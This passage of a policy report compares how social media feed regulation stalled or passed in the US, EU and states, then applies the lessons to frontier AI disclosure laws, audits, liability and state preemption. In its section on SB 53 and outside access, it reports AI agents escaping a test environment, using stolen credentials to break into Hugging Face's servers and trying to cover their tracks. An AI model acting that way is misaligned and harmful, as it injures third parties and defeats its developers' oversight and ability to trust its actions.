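However, the cases being compared differ in several ways. The companies are mostly American, and the First Amendment does not apply in Europe. Most of the DSA negotiations also took place while Joe Biden was president. Gorwa recalls that support for a French tax on American technology companies disappeared in 2019 after Donald Trump threatened tariffs on French wine and cheese. Trump's threats over digital rules came in 2025, after the DSA had become law.

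The bolder European proposals failed despite an easier procedure. Parliament rejected Christel Schaldemose's plan to turn profiling off by default, as well as the plan for outside recommenders. The proposal that passed lets users switch to a feed without profiling. It burdened companies less because they design that feed themselves and most users never look for it.

### What each party wanted

People in industry, government and campaign groups told Gorwa they expected the parties to agree only on subjects that appear non-political, such as child safety, sex trafficking and terrorism. That forecast has held up well. Since then Congress has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images, and the children's packages are the only bills on feeds to have won a floor vote.

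Participants disagree about why the parties fought over Section 230. Carl Szabo of NetChoice told Roll Call in December 2021 that both parties were trying to "work the referees" before the 2022 elections, using the threat of new laws to influence moderation. Mike Doyle, the subcommittee's chairman, said the companies "would like nothing more than for Congress to fight amongst itself". Szabo represented the companies and Doyle was promoting his party's bills, so neither was neutral.

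The parties' disagreement over which posts were harmful cannot be the whole explanation. Thune's bill, the ACCESS Act and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act all stalled, even though each had sponsors from both parties and none required the parties to agree on that question.

Comparing bills by the same senator controls for more differences, and it suggests that narrower bills get further. Congress did not adopt Richard Durbin's 2025 amendment to repeal Section 230, according to Lawfare, but his STOP CSAM Act, which is limited to child sexual exploitation, is among the Senate's proposed amendments to the defence bill. Josh Hawley, Durbin's Republican partner on the STOP CSAM Act, also sponsors the much broader ACCESS Act, which has had no vote in this Congress. Ted Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act, also narrow, became law in 11 months.

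Almost no politician defends child abuse images or intimate images published without consent, and the First Amendment gives such material little or no protection. Comparing narrow bills on this material with broader ones therefore can't show whether the narrow bills did better because the parties agreed or because they were legally safer.

### How many people can say no

Gorwa points out that since 1979 neither party has held 60 Senate seats, except briefly in 2009 and 2010. A contested bill therefore needs votes from both parties, and it also needs the support of committee chairs and leaders in both chambers.

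If a bill needs five approvals, from a committee and the leadership in each chamber and from the president, and has a 70% chance of getting each, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Anyone investigating its failure would find a person who said no, but even if that person's approval had been certain from the start, the bill would have had only a 24% chance.

The Senate passed one version of the children's bills in 2024 and the House passed another in 2026, each by a large majority, but the two chambers have never passed the same text. When the House voted, Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that key senators saw little chance for the House version.

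State governments face fewer obstacles. In early 2024 one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 40 of the 50 states, which Gorwa considers one reason so many platform laws came from states. Texas Democrats delayed the 2021 moderation bill until the regular session ended. Governor Greg Abbott then called two special sessions and signed the bill in September.

Controlling the government does not guarantee speed, though. Britain's ruling party had a parliamentary majority for most of the 6.3 years in the table, but some of its members opposed the duty on adults' legal content, and the country changed prime minister four times. Gorwa contrasts Britain with Canada, where several similar drafts had failed to become law by late 2024.

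The number of obstacles also doesn't explain why some bills pass and others don't. The Congress that abandoned the amplification bills passed the CHIPS Act, a large subsidy programme for semiconductor factories. A House staff member quoted by Gorwa attributed that success to backing from the president and from both parties' leaders in both chambers. No bill on recommender systems has had all that support. Bills also lose their advocates in Congress, as the amplification bills lost Tom Malinowski and Doyle. Mollenkamp reported in November 2026 that Durbin had only weeks left in the Senate.

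### What lobbying achieved

Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). The figure covers lobbying on every subject, so it cannot show how hard Meta worked against any one bill.

Suspicion centres on the House Republican leaders. Salon's *Mike Johnson's Meta problem* (2024) noted that Speaker Mike Johnson called KOSA, the Senate's children's bill, "very problematic" in late 2024, a few weeks before Meta announced an AI data centre in his home state of Louisiana. A television host later asked Johnson why he had left the bill out of a government funding package, and Johnson thanked Meta for its investment, according to *After Blocking KOSA, Speaker Johnson Thanks Meta for Multi-Billion-Dollar Data Center* (2024), a press release from the campaign group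 The Tech Oversight Project, which put the investment at $10 billion. In March 2026, Axios' *Why Speaker Johnson is under pressure over Zuckerberg meeting* (2026) reported that the parents' group ParentsSOS could not get meetings with Johnson or the majority leader, Steve Scalise, while Johnson had met Mark Zuckerberg.

None of this proves that Meta changed anyone's mind. A company may choose a data centre site for many reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* reports another motive from Scalise's spokesperson, who said the bill could lead companies to restrict conservative posts. Republicans had complained since 2018 that platforms did this. Access to senators did not stop the bill from advancing either. Roll Call photographed Zuckerberg after a meeting in Thune's office that same March, and in August a Senate committee approved the children's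 bill with Thune's provisions in it.

Hoodline's *Meta plays Capitol Hill hardball to dodge kids safety lawsuits* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says Meta privately offered to drop its opposition to KOSA if the bill were amended to give the company immunity. Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Axios that Meta would accept a duty of care in exchange for its "pound of flesh". This suggests Meta was bargaining over the law's terms as well as trying to stop it.

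Companies had a clearer success in Florida. In April 2021, when the state's moderation bill was close to passing, lobbyists for Disney and Comcast obtained an exemption for any company that owned a theme park. The bill became law despite opposition from groups representing Facebook and Google. Gorwa also found that pressure from the European Commission, rather than industry lobbying, softened Germany's 2017 law on hate speech.

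Lobbying and procedure are hard to separate because opponents need to block a bill at only one step. In the five-step example, cutting the bill's chance at one step from 70% to 35% halves its overall chance, to about 8%. Differences between two versions of a bill give opponents another opportunity. Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's co-author, told reporters in June 2026 that industry lobbyists could exploit misunderstandings about how the House and Senate texts differed.

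### One governor, two bills

Utah is the best test of whether constitutional doubts stop laws. In 2021 its Republican legislature passed a bill that, like those in Florida and Texas, restricted how platforms could remove users. Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, vetoed it, although his brother-in-law was its main champion. He cited the expense of defending a law that courts would probably overturn. In March 2025 Cox signed the Digital Choice Act, which regulates the transfer of data but not moderation or ranking. The governor and ruling party were the same, but the second measure interfered much less with platforms' choices.

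The same warning had no effect in Florida. Joe Geller, a Democratic state representative, told colleagues that they would waste public money defending a law they had good reason to think unconstitutional. Gorwa's explanation is that court cases take years, so legislators get credit for acting long before a judge can embarrass them by striking down the law.

Constitutional doubts explain less about which proposals advanced in Congress. Large majorities voted for children's bills that NetChoice considers unconstitutional, while Thune's switch, which is easier to defend on constitutional grounds, never got a vote of its own. Legal caution probably affected what the bills contained, since the House left out the harms most closely tied to lawful speech.

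### Utah and Virginia

Utah's Digital Choice Act took seven weeks to go from the start of deliberation on 6 February 2025 to final adoption on 27 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interoperability requirement in Utah Digital Choice Act (HB 418)*. Virginia's version, SB 85, failed on 9 March 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 85* (2026).

Republicans controlled Utah's whole government and Democrats controlled Virginia's, so divided government can't account for the difference. The idea also appealed to both parties. *California Looks at Utah Approach to Online Data* (Oxford, 2026) reported that a California Democrat planned to copy Utah's act. *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending* (Stout, 2026), a critical article, counted five states considering similar bills that year.

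Virginia's broader bill would also have required operators of AI models to let users move their "contextual data", which probably means what a chatbot has stored about them. A House committee's rewritten version of Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 85* (2026) changed "model operators" to "deployers" in the title. That version is dated the day the bill failed, so legislators were still deciding whom to cover. NetChoice testified that the required connections would act as security back doors and that the bill violated the First Amendment.

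Utah's legislators passed their act before fixing its problems. They later postponed it and approved Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which require people's consent before someone else can transfer their comments. Virginia's sponsors had to deal with the objections before passage. This comparison cannot establish whether the AI provisions, industry testimony or the legislative calendar defeated Virginia's sponsors.

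### A missing regulator and disputed evidence

Gorwa also notes that no American agency has clear authority over digital services. The FTC, which many of the bills would have put in charge, has little more than 1,000 employees, while the Agricultural Marketing Service has 4,600. A shortage of staff could make a new law ineffective, but it is a weak explanation for why the bills stalled. The EU and Britain gave regulators new powers in the same laws that created the duties they enforce, and Congress did the same for the FTC in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

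Disputed evidence of harm is not a strong explanation either. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media* (2025) concluded that social media may harm some minors, particularly girls, and may benefit others. Legislators in California and Britain acted despite the same uncertainty. The large experiments on ranking came too late to affect the amplification bills, which had lapsed before researchers began publishing the results in 2023.

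Uncertainty may have influenced the House's list of harms, which leaves out those that are hardest to trace to a feed, but legal caution would have produced the same list.

### Children, then AI

Focusing on children helped the bills. According to Fortune (2026), Congress did more on child online safety in two days of March 2026 than it had in nearly a decade. A House committee approved age rules for app stores on the first day and the KIDS Act on the second.

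Generative AI cannot have caused the early failures. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Thune's bill was three years old and the amplification bills were about five weeks from expiring. AI has since complicated negotiations. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that KOSA's Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, was working with the White House on a package that would combine the bill with preemption of some state AI laws. *Kids safety package wins House approval* lists that preemption among the reasons for the impasse between the House and Senate. A legislator who supports limits on children's feeds might therefore vote against the package to protect a state AI law.

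The House has never voted on a children's bill with a duty of care, so nobody knows whether its leaders blocked a bill that would have passed or one that would have failed. December's defence bill may provide a partial test. The STOP CSAM Act has sponsors from both parties, covers child sexual abuse material, which nobody defends, and would need no floor time of its own. If negotiators drop it from the defence bill, neither a partisan split nor a crowded calendar would be a convincing explanation. The more likely reasons would be industry's opposition to new liability and objections from people who want to protect encryption, and it would be hard to tell which was responsible.

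## What does the record suggest about disclosure, audits and outside access for frontier AI?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. The record on feeds suggests that such requirements will achieve little on their own, because platforms could satisfy disclosure rules with vague wording, withdraw outside access they had granted and pick their own auditors. The AI laws share several of these weaknesses. But the comparison has limits, mainly because some information about AI models is dangerous to publish and governments can test the models themselves.

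### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

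With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, but the text published by the New York State Senate allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Illinois act goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year.

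The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outsiders to carry out some of the evaluations, unless the new model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

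The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding.

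| | Main duties | Who chooses the outside checker | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | No outside check required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | No outside check required | $1 million for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois act | Much the same, plus yearly audits | The company | $3 million per violation | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
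| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | The company under the code; the Commission can also run its own evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Outside auditors, internal controls, board reviews | The company | None | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |

### Disclosure without a standard

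Legislators kept disclosure requirements but dropped stronger duties. In 2024 the California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, "very light-touch". It lists what was removed or weakened, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York's final act also has no audit requirement and sets lower fines than the first version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

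Companies had little reason to fight disclosure because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, though several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments. European lawmakers likewise kept the duty to explain ranking but did not adopt the non-profiling default or the plan for outside recommenders. Laws can go further than disclosure, however, as Illinois did when it adopted audits ten months after California had dropped them.

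The weakness of SB 53 is that it requires companies to describe their approach without saying what an adequate approach would be. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that helps more than three out of ten untrained volunteers with a step in making a pathogen, and another promises to "apply appropriate safeguards". Both then release models that help four out of ten. California can fine the first developer for breaking its own framework, but the second has probably broken nothing, although its model is just as dangerous. The act asks companies to describe how they define their risk thresholds but lets them decide how precise to be, so a more precise developer is easier to fine.

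The maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The Digital Services Act's maximum of 6% would be $30 million for the same company.

SB 53's definition of a critical incident also has gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but it would have to be on the scale of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in the act's definition. The only other relevant category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic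 risk and outside a test meant to provoke the deception. The agents did try to cover their tracks, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), so OpenAI may have had to report the episode. A less forthcoming company could have disputed every part of that definition. The public would not have seen the report anyway, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only a yearly summary without names.

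Published promises still have some legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or misleads people about its compliance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Facebook had no such duty when it changed its ranking formula in 2018. The first New Mexico verdict against Meta rested partly on what the company had said about the safety of its apps. A state attorney general could test the statements in a published framework in a similar way, though SB 53 excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

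### Access by permission

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Social media platforms have rarely given researchers as much help.

By 9 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported Korbak's account that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company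 gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

The episode matters for outside testing whichever account is right, because evaluators learn much from a company's staff, and employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will share less. The three researchers said the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

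California's whistleblower rules would not clearly have protected such conversations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators, even those the company has hired.

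None of the three state laws gives evaluators a right to test a model. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how much outsiders took part in its assessments, but a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. The law does remove one obstacle to early testing, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as releasing it and so does not trigger the duty to publish a report.

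An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release, but only if developers agree (Newsday, 2026). Developers would give access for up to a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Twitter's free research access and Meta's CrowdTangle were also voluntary, and both ended when the companies' priorities changed.

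Researchers who test released AI models without an arrangement with the developer risk losing their accounts, as Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy did at Facebook. Checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon means asking it to, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who do such research in good faith. An open letter supporting the proposal urged AI companies not to deter research into their products as social media platforms had. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give similar protection in law to researchers who study platforms, but an AI company could withdraw a voluntary promise, just as a platform can withdraw voluntary access to data.

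The European law is stronger on this point, since the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But it gives academics no equivalent of their right to apply for platform data under the Digital Services Act. They may get a limited version of that right indirectly, because ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine under that act.

### Who writes the auditor's test, and who pays

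The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's audits as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring proof that the processes work, and compares the audits with those under the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act audits offer a model but also show what can go wrong, because platforms hired their own auditors, who had to devise much of the test themselves.

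Illinois has kept the first of those features, since the developer hires the auditor, and has partly kept the second. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a compliance audit under a law that largely follows California's and New York's. An auditor would therefore check a developer's conduct against both the act and the developer's own framework. In the pathogen example, the company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could expect the more favorable report.

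Amendments dealt with some of this before the bill passed. The Daily Herald reported that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, after Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency raised concerns. Clearer qualifications may well improve the audits, but Anthropic's influence shows how much depends on such details. Legislators also moved the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives about a year and a half to build the expertise auditors will need, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

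The White House accord leaves less time, and companies will hire auditors before the standards exist. They are to have auditors by 31 December, while The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can replace the auditor without breaking any law.

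The small number of developers makes this dependence worse. EY could withstand losing one platform because it has thousands of other clients. A specialist firm serving only the accord's six signatories would lose a sixth of its possible market with each client that left. A public body could reduce this dependence by assigning the auditors and paying them from a charge on the industry. New York and Illinois already charge large developers to cover the cost of administering their laws, but neither uses the money that way.

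### Could the First Amendment stop these laws?

The closest test so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The AI company xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to speak and to give away trade secrets, and that the law was too vague about what developers must publish. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

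Developers would probably cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* as a precedent against AB 2013. But AB 2013 is easier to defend, because a description of training data is closer to an ordinary fact about a product than the reports on racism and disinformation in that case.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts, such as a model's release date, and judgments, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A developer could argue in court that the lenient test for uncontroversial facts does not apply, quoting the legislature's own committee analysis, which acknowledges "considerable disagreement among experts" about the danger from rogue AI. California would have good counterarguments. Companies define their own thresholds under SB 53, so the state does not dictate the conclusion, and a risk of mass casualties is closer to the subject of a product warning than to a political dispute.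 The disclosures are also more clearly linked to preventing harm than the user counts that a judge stopped California from requiring of social media companies.

No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. Developers that already published frameworks had less to gain from a lawsuit than X did, and a developer could look evasive if it sued to keep its safety plans secret. The Illinois act may be a better target for a challenge. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the act includes rules on publishing audit results, so a developer could have to publish an outsider's opinion that it fell short.

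### Where the comparison with platforms fails

Platforms that hide how much a comment counts in their ranking formula are mostly protecting their business or stopping people from gaming the feed. But withholding the details of a test of an AI model's biological weapons knowledge may protect the public, because the model's correct answers could serve as instructions. SB 53 therefore lets companies redact their documents to protect public safety and national security as well as trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

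Because of this danger, some scholars look to how other industries are audited. Merlin Stein and colleagues' *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) draws on nine auditing regimes from other fields. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private firms under public supervision handle governance audits and tests done through ordinary use of the model. On that view, it would be a mistake to open the most sensitive material to hundreds of university teams, as the Digital Services Act tries to do for platform data. California's expert working group also used the precedent of the tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. That comparison supports disclosure, and it would also fit Facebook's unpublished research on teenagers.

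Outsiders also need different things from the two industries. The harm from a feed depends on what it showed each of millions of people, and only the platform has those records. Anyone with an account can question a released chatbot. But the public cannot reach the models that companies use internally, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

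Governments have also built testing bodies for AI that they never had for feeds. Britain's AI Security Institute and a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have staff who can test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. When Facebook changed the News Feed's formula in 2018, no public agency had the staff to run a comparable test. The AI testing bodies can also handle material that is too dangerous to publish, which weakens the case for copying the European scheme for vetted researchers.

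Official testing can be as hard for the public to check as a company's own testing. In September 2026, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework behind the June order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models. The coalition asked for the rules of the review, so the government could meet the request without releasing any dangerous test results.

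## What does the record suggest about liability, state law and timing for frontier AI?

Courts will probably make AI companies pay for some harms before Congress writes a liability rule, because Section 230 gives the companies little protection for text that their own models write. The history of feeds suggests that overriding state AI rules before a federal one exists would be risky, since Congress has spent seven years on bills about feeds without enacting one. The case for acting early is weaker than its supporters suggest, but delay could do more harm with AI than it did with feeds. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three substantial bills on frontier AI that its members had written.

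### The three federal bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of the four House sponsors of the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2021. In June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would have imposed duties that increased with a developer's size and included independent audits and incident reports. Trahan revised the bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

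Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

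| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Needs approval first | Must meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
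| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

The second row matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company has finished a model and the evaluators cannot agree whether it is dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model until the regulator decided, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could release the model if the regulator took too long. The SAFE draft would require testing even before internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

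The SAFE draft also contains the only limit on speed. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and keep to bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, but a contested bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. His White House accord with six companies, signed two weeks later, relies on voluntary promises.

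### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 probably does not protect AI companies from liability for what their models write, although no Supreme Court ruling settles the question. The immunity covers information "provided by another information content provider", and the statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a sentence seems to be at least partly responsible for it. At the *Gonzalez v. Google* hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that software that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing among other people's material and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said much the same.

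The harder cases involve a model that repeats what other people wrote.

| What the system does | Would Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|
| A search engine lists a web page that contains a false accusation | Yes |
| A chatbot quotes the accusation word for word and links to the page | Probably |
| A chatbot combines five pages and adds an accusation that none of them made | Probably not |
| A chatbot encourages a user to hurt herself | Almost certainly not |
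| An AI agent breaks into a company's server | No, because the claim has nothing to do with publishing |

If Maya's app had talked to her through a chatbot instead of sending her other people's videos, her parents would have been in a much stronger position, because the company could not have said that somebody else wrote the messages.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to remove the remaining doubt in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have withdrawn the immunity from claims involving generative AI. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed a year later. Its definition was broad enough to cover a platform that merely hosted a user's AI-edited photograph, so it would have changed the law on hosting as well as on chatbots.

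Later bills addressed liability itself rather than immunity. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones. By contrast, a bill that Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced that June would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI, though how easily would depend on whether the final text let developers avoid liability by proving they had taken care.

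### Will juries move before Congress again?

Courts are already hearing liability claims against AI chatbot companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company based its defence mainly on the First Amendment and did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, saying she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and seven more suits against the company followed in November.

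Garcia's case took 15 months from filing to settlement. Families began suing over addictive feeds in 2022, but the first of their cases didn't reach a jury until 2026, partly because the two sides spent years arguing about which claims Section 230 allowed. Chatbot cases mostly don't involve that argument, so they should move faster. Plaintiffs can still lose on other grounds. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to an embezzlement case. The one person who saw the claim did not believe it, and Walters had suffered no damage.

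Settlements also limit what courts can achieve. A private settlement compensates one family without setting a rule that other companies must follow. The states' settlement with Meta did more because it was public and required changes to the product.

Lawsuits work much better for this kind of harm, in which a product injures an identifiable person, than for catastrophic risk. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected payout is only $1 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to spend a fifth as much on prevention as the risk justifies.

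The Buffalo case points to another obstacle. When New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal in November 2026, it considered the gunman's actions too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of the platforms' design. A developer would make the same argument about a terrorist who used its model to make a weapon. Its published risk assessments might undercut that argument by showing that it had foreseen this misuse. California's and New York's disclosure laws could therefore strengthen such lawsuits, though neither law mentions them.

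State legislators have mostly avoided liability provisions since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes bills in California, New York and Michigan as shifting from liability towards transparency after the controversy over that bill. Congress has found children an easier subject than liability. In June 2026, Schiff and John Curtis, who also wrote the Algorithm Accountability Act on feeds, introduced a bill on children's use of AI chatbots, including their emotional dependence on them.

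### The fight over state AI laws

Congress spent 2025 debating whether to stop states from regulating AI before it had a federal standard to replace state rules. In May the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of a budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium so that states wanting certain federal broadband money would have to comply, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

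Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led that vote, drew on the history of feeds to argue that Congress could not block states from protecting people until it had passed laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Her later package with the White House would have combined that act with preemption of some state AI laws, which is consistent with her argument.

Republicans tried again in November, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that failed too. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot override a state statute by itself.

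The proposals of 2026 became narrower with each attempt:

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| June | Great American AI Act (draft) | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models |
| December | FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE | None that are stronger |

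The June draft would have left state rules on chatbots and on the use of AI in place, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* warned that it could override the frontier laws of all three states that had them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption made it do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made a similar objection in a report that ArcaMax reprinted, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

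The movement went in more than one direction. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Supporters of preemption worry about a patchwork of 50 state rules. The argument is stronger for frontier models than for feeds. A platform can switch off personalised ranking for teenagers in California alone, as SB 976 requires, but a developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state's demand for more testing would affect everyone who uses it. But the patchwork so far consists of three states with similar laws, and a company that satisfies the strictest one has done most of what the others require.

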